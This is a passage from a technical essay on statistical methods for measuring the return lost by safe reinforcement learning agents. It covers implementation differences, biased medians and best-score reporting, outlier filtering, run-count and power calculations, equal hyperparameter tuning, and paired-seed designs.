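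Five years later, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found that the problem persisted. They ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari video games, with five runs per game, and matched the settings as closely as they could. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The developers of one of the weaker two traced its results to a misleading code example, so the results were partly due to how a careful user would set up the program.

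The three stronger implementations had similar averages over all 56 games but differed significantly on nine. Testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three such differences by chance, so a few of the nine may be due to chance. The difference on Atlantis was certainly real. The original PPO program, which allowed longer episodes, scored 2.09 million, and the other two scored 0.88 and 0.95 million. When Hundal and colleagues capped episodes at the same length in all three, the original program's score fell to 0.85 million. A difference in episode length would be especially damaging in safety work, because it can change both the return and the constraint cost.

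Hundal and colleagues also repeated three experiments by Islam and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, using a different implementation of the same algorithm, DDPG. Islam and colleagues had found that the largest of three networks and unscaled rewards were clearly best, and that a batch size of 128 was best. In the repeat, the largest network tied with a smaller one and the three reward scales tied, while the batch size result held. Hundal and colleagues describe the first two results as flipped, but no setting that had previously done worse came out ahead. Both studies used five runs per setting on a single task, so some of the change may be due to seed variation, and a tie between five-run averages is weak evidence that two settings are equally good.

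*On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, compares OmniSafe's version of PPO with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The three returns are 4,296, 2,607 and 1,781 on Ant Velocity, and 113, 38 and 274 on Swimmer Velocity. If a safe agent earned 2,000 on Ant Velocity, its performance cost would be 2,296 against the first baseline, 607 against the second and −219 against the third. An experimenter who copies the unconstrained result from another library or an earlier paper therefore can't even be sure whether the cost is positive or negative.

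### Biased medians on Atari 100k

Many researchers report one score for a whole set of tasks, which adds another source of error. Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games that limits the agent to 100,000 steps in each, equal to two or three hours of play. Researchers rescale every score so that random play is 0 and average human play is 1, average the runs for each game, and report the median across games. Most published results used three or five runs per game, and a few used ten or twenty.

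Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each game, then drew small sets of those runs to see what an experimenter with fewer runs might have reported. The median scores varied so much between sets that the published ranking of the algorithms was unreliable. For example, OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. The researchers also compared a third algorithm, SPR, with itself, using separate sets of runs, and the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set.

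The median from a small sample is also biased, meaning its average over many experiments differs from the true median. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed by 0.03 from that for 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

To see where the bias comes from, suppose a benchmark has three games. Every agent scores 0 on the first and is equally likely to score 0 or 1 in a run on each of the other two. The true averages are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the sample median is 1 only if the agent scores 1 on both of the other games, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 0, so the expected sample median is 0.25. If every agent scored 1 on the first game instead, the expected sample median would be 0.75.

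If a safety mechanism made the agent score exactly 0.5 on both uncertain games every time, the true median would still be 0.5 and the performance cost would be zero. But one-run experiments would on average show a gain of 0.25 from the mechanism in the first version of the benchmark and a loss of 0.25 in the second. Averaging a hundred such experiments would not remove the error. This matters for safety comparisons because safety mechanisms often change how much runs vary, and when they do, the biases in the two arms don't cancel.

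Agarwal and colleagues then re-examined published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. They compared nine algorithms on six tasks, mostly using individual runs that the original researchers supplied. The original papers had claimed that eight of the nine improved on at least one of the others. Most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had supposedly improved on, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported gains came from chance. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they estimated only a 40–50% probability that the algorithm UCB-DrAC would beat the earlier PLR on a randomly chosen game, although the UCB-DrAC paper had claimed an improvement.

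Two algorithms can differ even when their intervals overlap, so some of the claimed gains may be real but too small for the available runs to confirm. Selective publication probably makes the problem worse, since a lucky set of runs is easier to publish as an improvement. In safety research, selective publication would tend to make performance costs look too small, because most papers that measure such a cost also propose the mechanism being tested.

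### Reporting the best score

Returns rise and fall during training, so the highest point on a training curve is usually above the final agent's return. Islam and colleagues report both the average return and the maximum average return for TRPO. After 5,000 rounds of training on Half-Cheetah, the maximum was 5,197, 4% higher than the average of 5,011. On Hopper, where returns are less stable, the maximum was 3,476, 44% higher than the average of 2,421.

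Reporting the best of several scores has reversed a published ranking. The paper that introduced CURL, one of the five Atari algorithms, reported the best of ten evaluations during training and compared it with ordinary scores for DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, its result was far above CURL's published one. When they scored both algorithms at the end of training, the evidence strongly favoured DER. They found a similar problem with SUNRISE, whose reported score for each game was the best from eight groups of settings. They applied that procedure to DER with a dummy setting that changed nothing, and the increase in DER's score explained much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

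If a paper reports the safe agent's maximum return but the unconstrained agent's final return, the performance cost will look too small. Using the maximum for both doesn't solve the problem, because it inflates the noisier agent's result more. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed readings lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose both agents have a true return of 30 and are evaluated ten times, with a standard deviation between evaluations of 5 for the unconstrained agent and 2 for the safe one. The expected maxima are 37.7 and 33.1, which gives a false performance cost of 4.6. If the safe agent is the noisier one, the constraint falsely appears to improve performance.

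Lagrangian agents are prone to the second case. According to a case study in OmniSafe's documentation, PPO-Lag's constraint violations swing widely during training. The agent's return may well peak while the multiplier is low and the robot is driving through the hazards. A paper that reports this peak return alongside the constraint cost at the end of training would combine results from two different policies, making them look like a single agent that is both successful and safe.

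Choosing the best seeds has much the same effect as choosing the best moment. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known 2018 comparison in which SAC outperformed DDPG on Half-Cheetah over five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower than the published one and its spread was wider. The average matched after they added an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the original code examples but not in the paper. The spread came close to the published one only when they kept the best five of the 30 runs. This doesn't prove that the original team selected its seeds, since five ordinary runs can have a small spread by luck. When Patterson and colleagues tuned DDPG properly, it was competitive with SAC, and probably better when neither had the random opening phase.

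Keeping only the best five of 30 normally distributed runs raises an arm's mean by about 1.45 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points for the unconstrained runs and 3 for the safe runs, selecting this way in both arms raises the measured performance cost by about 10 points, while selecting only in the safe arm lowers it by about 4.

### Deleting the worst results

The OmniSafe case study compares safe algorithms by the distribution of their episode returns and constraint costs over five seeds. It evaluates them partly by their "extremes", which it defines as the maximum constraint violation. But according to the plot captions, the data exclude points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the observations this measure needs.

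Suppose an agent plays 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25. Its constraint cost is 10 in 980 episodes and 1,000 in the other 20, when it gets stuck in a hazard. The average is 29.8, so the agent is unsafe. The standard deviation is 139, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the average is about 446. Once the episodes above the cut-off are removed, the average and the maximum are both 10, and the agent appears to be well within the limit.

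When data take only two values, as in this example, the rarer value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean whenever it makes up less than a tenth of the data. The rule therefore deletes severe violations because they are rare, although rare severe violations are often what a safety mechanism is supposed to prevent. In a set of ten or fewer values, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule could never remove a whole run from a five-run experiment. It can distort results only when someone applies it to pooled episodes or to points along the training curves.

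OmniSafe's benchmark results suggest that one bad evaluation can greatly change how safe an algorithm appears. On level 2 of Point Goal, P3O's constraint cost averaged 65.8, with a standard deviation of 195.8. Constraint cost can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the mean implies a few very large values. If the figures come from ten evaluations, as in OmniSafe's comparison of PPO programs, then one evaluation must have had a constraint cost above 600 while the other nine averaged about 4. Without that evaluation, P3O would look almost perfectly safe instead of averaging more than twice the limit.

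Filtering episodes can bias the measured performance cost in either direction. Removing episodes in which a safe robot froze and earned no reward makes the cost look smaller. Removing crashes from the unconstrained arm makes it look larger. Removing unsafe episodes in which the robot took a high-reward shortcut also makes it look larger, because the safe arm's return falls. An experimenter who filters returns and constraint costs separately may end up comparing two different sets of episodes.

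Some researchers discard whole runs. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2017 that papers often reported only the best few of several runs. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping or repeating a run because its training diverged, since the algorithm itself may be the cause. They also warn that on a single task, the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, can hide the occasional agent that fails completely. It is more useful for summarising many tasks when a few are trivial or nearly impossible.

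### Few checks on safe reinforcement learning

Almost all the re-examinations described so far concern algorithms with no safety limit. For safe methods, the nearest equivalents are the ten-run comparisons by Tomilin and colleagues and by Spoor and colleagues. These usefully test methods under common conditions, but neither repeats a published measurement of performance cost with many more runs. It is therefore uncertain how many published performance costs such repeats would confirm.

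Five-run experiments are still in use. The benchmark command supplied with *SB-TRPO* (2025), a trust-region method for strict safety limits, trains each agent with five seeds, and OmniSafe's benchmark script also lists five. OmniSafe's results vary widely even for return. On level 1 of Point Goal, PPO earned 25.4 with a standard deviation of 5.4, and PPO-Lag earned 13.0 with a standard deviation of 7.0. If those are standard deviations across five runs in each arm, the performance cost is 12.5 with a standard error of 3.9, and a 95% t interval would run from roughly 3 to 22. The data would then support a loss of return, but the loss could be anywhere from an eighth to more than four fifths of PPO's return.

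## Planning the number of runs and the tuning

With five runs per arm, OmniSafe's results give an interval of about 3 to 22 reward units for the performance cost of PPO-Lag on Point Goal. An experimenter who knows roughly how much runs vary can predict the width of such an interval before training any agents. They can also reverse the calculation to find how many runs they need for a chosen precision.

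### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

Suppose an experimenter trains n agents in one arm and averages k evaluation episodes for each. Trained agents differ in quality, with standard deviation σ_run, and each agent's return varies from episode to episode, with standard deviation σ_episode. The variance of the arm's mean, which is the square of its standard error, is

σ_run²/n + σ_episode²/(nk).

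More episodes shrink only the second term. The table takes σ_run = 4 and σ_episode = 8.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1.06 |

If the standard deviation between runs is 4, the standard error with five runs can't fall below 4/√5, or about 1.79, however many episodes the agents play. Ten runs of ten episodes each give a smaller standard error than five runs of 1,000 episodes each, with a fiftieth of the total episodes. If the analysis counts each episode as a separate run, the calculated standard error can wrongly fall below this limit.

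Experimenters can estimate the two terms by evaluating the same trained agents again. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for two agents in a grid world, one with memory in its network and one without. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for the agent with memory and 37% for the agent without. The number of runs an experiment needs is proportional to the variance, so even unlimited evaluation episodes would have reduced the number of runs by at most the same percentages.

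Changing only the training seed doesn't always capture all the variation between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds in each of three settings. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and re-evaluating a fixed agent added almost none. Most of the variation came from the data draw and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. A safety mechanism that learns from human demonstrations could have the same problem. If every run uses the same demonstrations, the spread between seeds leaves out the variation that new demonstrations would bring, so a claim about the method in general needs runs with different draws of demonstrations.

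The spread between seeds also depends on how well the agent performs. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a method that always fails varies little between seeds. A safe agent that never leaves its starting position would look very consistent, so experimenters should estimate the spread separately in each arm.

### The number of runs per arm

Let σ be the standard deviation of the runs' average returns, including any remaining evaluation noise, and assume that it is the same in both arms. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

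Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. If the true difference is Δ, then 80% of estimates land above Δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% of them to be significant, that point must lie at 1.96 standard errors, so

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the general formula,

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/Δ²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

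*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to scores between 0 and 1 with σ = 0.05. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99, because the required number of runs quadruples when the difference is halved.

Verma's figures come from training language models, but a σ of 0.05 is realistic elsewhere too. In *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), the average variance between seeds in four simulated environments ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043, which corresponds to a σ of 0.05 to 0.066. At the upper end, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 27 runs per arm instead of 16. Verma also warns against putting the wrong σ into the formula. Neither the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run nor the uncertainty from a small test set measures the variation between seeds.

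If the arms have different spreads, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ². If OmniSafe's standard deviations on Point Goal, 5.4 for PPO and 7.0 for PPO-Lag, describe the spread between runs, detecting a drop in return of 5 reward units takes 25 runs per arm, and detecting a drop of 10% of PPO's return, about 2.5 units, takes 96 per arm.

Estimating the size of a performance cost takes more runs than detecting that one exists. With σ = 0.05 and 16 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.6 points, so an estimated performance cost of 5 points could be anything from 1.4 to 8.6. An interval of ±w requires roughly 7.7 × (σ/w)² runs per arm, which is 48 for ±2 points and 192 for ±1 point.

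Experiments with too few runs also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With five runs per arm, a difference is significant in a t-test only if it is at least 1.46 times the measured standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 5 points, a true performance cost of 5 points can reach significance only when chance raises the measured cost to 7.3 points or more. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate the cost.

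Experimenters can reduce σ instead of adding runs. Verma found that one way of storing a model's weights at lower precision cut σ by about two thirds, which reduced the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Pairing runs across the two arms can also help.

### Small samples and small pilots

The formula treats σ as known, but experimenters have to estimate it from the same few runs. The t-test uses a larger multiplier to account for this. A common correction adds (z_α/2)²/4, or about one run per arm, which changes Verma's three answers to 17, 45 and 100.

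Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sample size and true difference. Their power figures for the t-test with normally distributed returns provide a check:

| Runs per arm | Δ = 0.5σ | Δ = σ | Δ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
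| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | |
| 50 | 69% | | |
| 100 | 94% | | |

The corrected formula gives 17 runs when Δ = σ, which fits the simulated power of 56% at 10 runs and 87% at 20. When Δ = 2σ it gives 5 runs, but power is then just under 80%, so 6 is safer. Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs for Δ = 0.5σ, but the formula gives 64. Power at 20 runs and Δ = σ barely changed when they replaced the normal distribution with a skewed or a two-peaked one.

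Five runs are common but often too few. As the table shows, a five-run experiment misses a performance cost 72% of the time even when the cost is as large as the standard deviation between runs. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a five-seed test in a noisy environment found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines. In simulations based on those five results, the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. A fifteen-seed test then found a significant difference from every baseline. The true power was probably lower than simulated, because resampling five values tends to understate how much new runs would vary.

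Experimenters often estimate σ from a pilot, a small trial before the main experiment. Three runs are far too few for this, because if returns are normally distributed, the sample standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time. In those cases, the experimenter would plan four or fewer runs per arm for a comparison that requires 16.

In the next table's example, a pilot gives a standard deviation of 0.05 and the experimenter wants to detect a 5-point difference. The last column replaces the pilot's estimate with a higher one, chosen to be at least as large as the true standard deviation 80% of the time.

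| Pilot runs | 95% interval for the true σ | Runs per arm, using the cautious σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 to 0.31 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.030 to 0.14 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.034 to 0.091 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.038 to 0.073 | 22 |

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, while *How Many Random Seeds?* recommends a pilot of at least 20, followed by more runs than the formula gives. The larger pilot is better when runs take little compute. In one of the calculations in *How Many Random Seeds?*, an unlucky but plausible pilot of five runs leads the experimenter to choose seven runs per arm when the right number is 17. The standard deviations in the paper's DDPG example are also unstable. They were 1,341 and 990 for the two variants with five runs each, but 1,086 and 1,454 with ten runs each, which reversed which variant appeared more variable.

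Δ should be the smallest performance cost that would change someone's decision. It should not be the difference observed in a pilot, because that estimate is as noisy as any other small experiment's result, and if it is large by chance, the main experiment will have too few runs.

Rare failures are another danger, because neither the pilot nor the formula accounts for them. In the PuddleWorld example, about one in 20 DQN agents failed badly, and Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed.

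Experimenters need to plan the number of runs, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely. When the arms do not actually differ, testing at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs still finds a significant difference about 14% of the time. Experimenters can safely extend an experiment if they fix the rule for doing so in advance. For example, they can plan to revise the number of runs once, based on the spread of the results and not on the difference between the arms.

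### Are five runs enough?

Tomilin and colleagues measured how precision improves with more runs in CRAX. They trained their eight methods, including unconstrained PPO, with 20 seeds on each of the eight tasks at the easiest level, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. For each number of seeds, they computed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over the methods and over both return and constraint cost.

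The average half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, the half-width with two seeds was 382%. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it remained at about 30% even with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

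On Point Push and Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 gave results that differed from them. The experimenter could not have detected this from the three-run interval alone.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the gains from using more than five seeds are small on most tasks, although they use ten in their main comparison. Whether five is enough depends on the size of the difference to be detected. A confidence interval with a half-width of 22% of the mean from five runs implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. If both arms vary that much and have similar means, the interval for the performance cost is about ±26% of the return. Five runs per arm could therefore show that a mechanism halves the return, but they would not reliably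 detect a loss of 10%.

The next table applies the corrected formula to three levels of spread from the study. The numbers are rough because the published widths combine return with constraint cost.

| Tasks | Standard deviation, % of mean | Runs per arm for a 25% loss | For a 10% loss | For a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, Point Circle | 7 | 3 | 9 | 32 |
| Average task | 18 | 9 | about 50 | about 200 |
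| Point Push, Spider Lift, Walker Pathway | 42 | 46 | about 280 | about 1,100 |

Even on an easy task, ten runs per arm may be too few to detect a small difference. PPO-Lag's return on Point Goal was 6% below PPO's. With a standard deviation of 7% in each arm, the confidence interval is about ±6.6%, so it just includes zero. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take 21 runs per arm.

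The slow improvement past five seeds is also weaker evidence for stopping than it looks. If the estimated spread stayed the same, doubling the runs from 10 to 20 would narrow the interval by about a third. On the hardest tasks it hardly narrowed, which suggests that the additional runs included failures that had not occurred in the first 10. The interval from 10 runs was too narrow, which is a reason to train more agents.

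### Tuning both arms equally

More runs can't correct a comparison between a well-tuned agent and a poorly tuned one. Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each update) can change the return by more than the safety mechanism does.

In CRAX, lowering PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three constrained methods on Point Push. PPO-Lag's return rose from 25 to 81, and P3O's rose from 34 to 82. PPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lag that adjusts its multiplier more responsively, rose from 31 to 81. All three methods' constraint costs stayed close to the limit. Raising the entropy coefficient, which encourages the agent to try varied actions, from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the three returns to between 70 and 75. Both are ordinary PPO settings unrelated to safety.

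Unconstrained PPO was not part of this search. With the clip range at 0.3, it earned 64.5 in the main comparison and PPO-Lag earned 26.6, a performance cost of 38, or 59%. If we compare the same PPO result with the retuned PPO-Lag, which earned 81.2, the performance cost becomes −17, a gain of 26%. Neither figure is a fair estimate. PPO might also improve with a clip range of 0.1, and if it reached 100, the performance cost would be 19. (The search used three runs of 300 million steps per setting and the main comparison ten runs of 500 million, but that difference is unlikely to explain a threefold change in return.)

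Patterson and colleagues recommend widening a hyperparameter search when the best value lies at the edge of the range. The best clip range on Point Push, 0.1, was the lowest that Tomilin and colleagues tried, so the constrained methods might do even better with a lower one.

Patterson and colleagues say that, at a minimum, every algorithm should get the same number of hyperparameter settings. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and gets six values, an algorithm with two should get six combinations, such as three values of one and two of the other. In safety comparisons, the constrained arm usually has all the baseline's hyperparameters plus its own, such as the multiplier's step size, so a grid of the same size covers the shared ones more coarsely. Drawing each hyperparameter's value at random for every trial avoids this problem, since 30 trials then test 30 values of the clip range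 in both arms.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) recommends 25 to 50 tuning trials as a compromise between compute and reliability. On its continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms still changed with the number of trials after their scores had begun to level off. Good scores in both arms therefore do not prove that the search was long enough to compare them.

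Researchers are more likely to neglect tuning the baseline than their own method, which they know better and have spent months adjusting. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a simple new agent clearly beat DQN on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, when DQN used settings tuned for another environment. Retuning DQN greatly improved its performance and removed the new agent's apparent advantage. They advise giving the baseline a slight advantage, if anything. This is appropriate for a researcher proposing a safety mechanism, because a stronger baseline makes the mechanism's performance loss look larger and so works against the researcher's own claim. A critic who wants to show that safety constraints greatly reduce performance should tune the constrained agent just as carefully as the baseline.

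### Separate runs for selection and evaluation

The best score in a hyperparameter search usually overstates the winning setting's true performance, because the setting was selected partly for its lucky runs. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. Suppose an experimenter tries 11 settings with three runs each, as Tomilin and colleagues did for PPO-Lag's shared hyperparameters on each task, and all 11 are equally good. On average, the highest of the 11 mean scores will exceed the true value by about 1.59 × σ/√3, or 0.92σ, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. If σ is 5 points, the excess is 4.6 points. If the experimenter tunes only the constrained arm and reports the winning score, a mechanism with no effect will appear to raise the return by that amount.

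Tuning both arms equally doesn't fully remove the bias, because picking the best score still favours the noisier arm. The remedy is to choose the settings with one group of runs, then train new agents with different seeds and report only their results. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) includes a checklist for reporting both groups of seeds, for example 0 to 4 for tuning and 5 to 9 for testing. It recommends at least five tuning seeds and the same tuning budget for every method. The five test seeds in the example are not a recommended number of evaluation runs.

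In the constrained arm, the experimenter normally picks the setting with the highest return among those that meet the cost limit. Luck affects both the measured return and the measured constraint cost. If the limit is 25, a setting whose true constraint cost is slightly higher can score 24 by chance and pass, so the experimenter also has to check the constraint cost in the new runs.

Fresh runs give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but the choice may still be wrong. A hundred evaluation runs can give a very narrow interval around the performance of a mediocre setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates 10,000 experiments that choose settings on two of six environments and then evaluate them on all six with 250 seeds. The experiments' conclusions varied widely when they used 100 seeds to choose the settings, and even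 more when they used three.

To show this uncertainty, Patterson and colleagues propose running about ten agents per setting, resampling those runs many times, and picking the best setting each time. The spread of the winning scores indicates how much the result depends on the selection. But the procedure uses the same runs to choose a setting and to score it, so the average winning score is still too high. The experimenter therefore needs fresh runs to measure the performance cost. Patterson and colleagues would generally avoid reporting results for the best settings, but a developer who intends to tune the agent before deploying it has little choice but to report them, because what matters is the performance cost that remains after tuning.

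Scores from a search can also differ from those in the main experiment for reasons other than luck. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' searches on Reacher Reach, PPO-Lag averaged 56.8 over three runs with its default settings and 500 million steps. With the same settings and number of steps, it averaged 100.2 over ten runs in their main comparison. All five methods in that search scored lower than in the main comparison, so some unreported difference between the two experiments may have contributed. Subtracting a score in one experiment from a score in the other could therefore show a large performance cost for a mechanism that has none.

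Tuning can easily use more computing time than the comparison itself. A search over 25 settings with five runs each takes 250 runs for the two arms. Detecting a 3-point difference with σ = 0.05 takes another 90. In CRAX, a PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so 340 such runs would take about three days. At Safety-Gymnasium's top simulation speed in Tomilin and colleagues' tests, about 20,000 steps per second, the same runs would take at least 98 days on one machine. An experimenter without that much computing time could shorten the runs or aim to detect a larger difference, but any cut to the search should be equal in both arms.

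## Pairing runs and when it helps

With σ at 5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 99 runs per arm if the two arms are independent. A paired design matches each run that uses the safety mechanism with one that doesn't but shares some of its randomness, and the experimenter analyses the difference within each pair. If the shared randomness affects both runs in the same way, subtracting one result from the other cancels it and leaves the effect of the mechanism.

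Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. To compare two ways of staffing a call centre, they simulate both with the same calls arriving at the same times, so that a busy morning cannot make one plan look worse than the other. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), the aim is for any difference in the results to come from the systems rather than from random fluctuations in the conditions.

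### The variance of a paired difference

Let a be the amount by which an unconstrained run's return differs from the mean of its arm, and let b be the same quantity for its constrained partner. The pair's difference in return then lies a − b from the mean difference, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaged over all possible pairs, a² becomes the variance s0² of the unconstrained arm and b² becomes the variance s1² of the constrained arm. The average of ab is the covariance, which equals ρ × s1 × s0. Here ρ is the correlation between partners, which is 1 if their returns rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Taking the mean of n independent pairs divides the variance by n, so

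variance of the mean difference = (s1² + s0² − 2ρ s1 s0)/n.

Without pairing, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. Pairing does not change the expected difference, because sharing randomness between the arms does not alter the distribution of returns within each arm. *FlowCred* (2026) uses the same formula in a method that trains text-to-video models by comparing candidates generated from the same seed.

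If both arms have the same standard deviation σ, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The number of pairs needed is therefore the unpaired number of runs per arm multiplied by 1 − ρ. For σ = 0.05, a 2-point difference and 80% power, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Pairs | Training runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 123 | 246 |
| 0 | 99 | 198 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 50 |
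| 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

A t-test needs about two more pairs than the table gives, which matters mainly in the last row.

Pairing cannot remove all the noise when a mechanism makes returns much more or less variable. Even with a correlation of 1, the variance of a single difference is (s1 − s0)².

OmniSafe's results for PPO and PPO-Lag on Point Goal give a performance cost of 12.5. If the published standard deviations describe five runs per arm, the unpaired interval is about 3 to 22. If those runs had been paired with a correlation of 0.9, the interval would have been about 8.5 to 16.5. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have been about 4.6 to 20.4, not much narrower than the unpaired interval.

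### Five pairs, two orders

The next table gives the returns of five pairs of agents. The last two columns use the same constrained returns in a different order, to imitate pairs whose members have little in common.

| Pair | Unconstrained | Constrained | Difference | Constrained, reordered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 21 | −6 |
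| 4 | 27 | 25 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 22 | 21 | 1 | 25 | −3 |
| Mean | 21.6 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 1.8 |

The estimated performance cost is 1.8 in both orders. An unpaired analysis ignores the order. The variances of the two arms are 20.3 and 25.7, so the standard error is √((20.3 + 25.7)/5) = 3.03. With a t multiplier of 2.306, the 95% interval runs from about −5.2 to 8.8, so the experimenter could not tell whether the mechanism lowers or raises the return.

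In the original order, the correlation is 0.99. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.84 and a standard error of 0.37. The multiplier is 2.776, and the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.8. The same ten returns now show a clear loss, because nearly all the variation was common to both runs in a pair.

In the second order, the correlation is 0.05. The paired standard error of the mean difference is 2.96, slightly below the unpaired one, but the paired interval, from about −6.4 to 10.0, is wider because the multiplier on the standard error is larger. An unpaired analysis estimates the spread from ten returns and subtracts one for each of the two means, which leaves eight degrees of freedom. A paired analysis has five differences and one mean, which leaves four. With fewer degrees of freedom, the estimate of the spread is less certain, so the multiplier is larger.

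With equal spreads in the two arms, the paired interval is therefore narrower than the unpaired one only if the sample correlation between paired runs exceeds about 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five, 0.14 with ten and 0.06 with twenty. Pairing carries almost no risk with twenty pairs, but with three it helps only if the runs are strongly correlated.

### How strongly do partners correlate?

The best case for pairing comes from economics. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement learning. In one arm the government learned to set taxes and spending, and in the other it could also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma ran both arms with the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals and measured the correlation between partners:

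| Government's goal | Correlation in GDP | Correlation in wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.96 |

When the government pursued both goals, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality that ranges from 0 to 1, by an estimated 0.039. The same 44 runs gave an interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. For GDP per person, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one, so matching its width would take about a hundred times as many unrelated runs.

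Sharma suspects that each seed leads the economy into one of a few distinct tax regimes, and that the basic income then makes only local adjustments within that regime. The distances between learned policies fit this explanation. Under the combined goal, the difference in average GDP between the two runs in a typical pair was about 6% of the difference between runs with different seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 50% to 70% across the goals, which fits the weaker correlations in that column.

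If this explanation is right, partners can correlate strongly without following the same path step by step. Suppose half of all seeds lead to returns around 10 and the other half to returns around 30, and each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. If partners always end up in the same group, their correlation is 100/104, or 0.96. If the safety mechanism moves a fifth of the seeds in each group to the other group, the correlation falls to 60/104, or 0.58. The gain from pairing therefore depends on whether the mechanism changes which kind of solution the agent finds.

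On Atari 100k, however, using the same seeds produced only a small correlation between runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, fixing the random number generators of Python, NumPy and JAX, the library that runs the network. They attribute the small correlation to graphics processors (GPUs), which do not always give the same result when they repeat a calculation.

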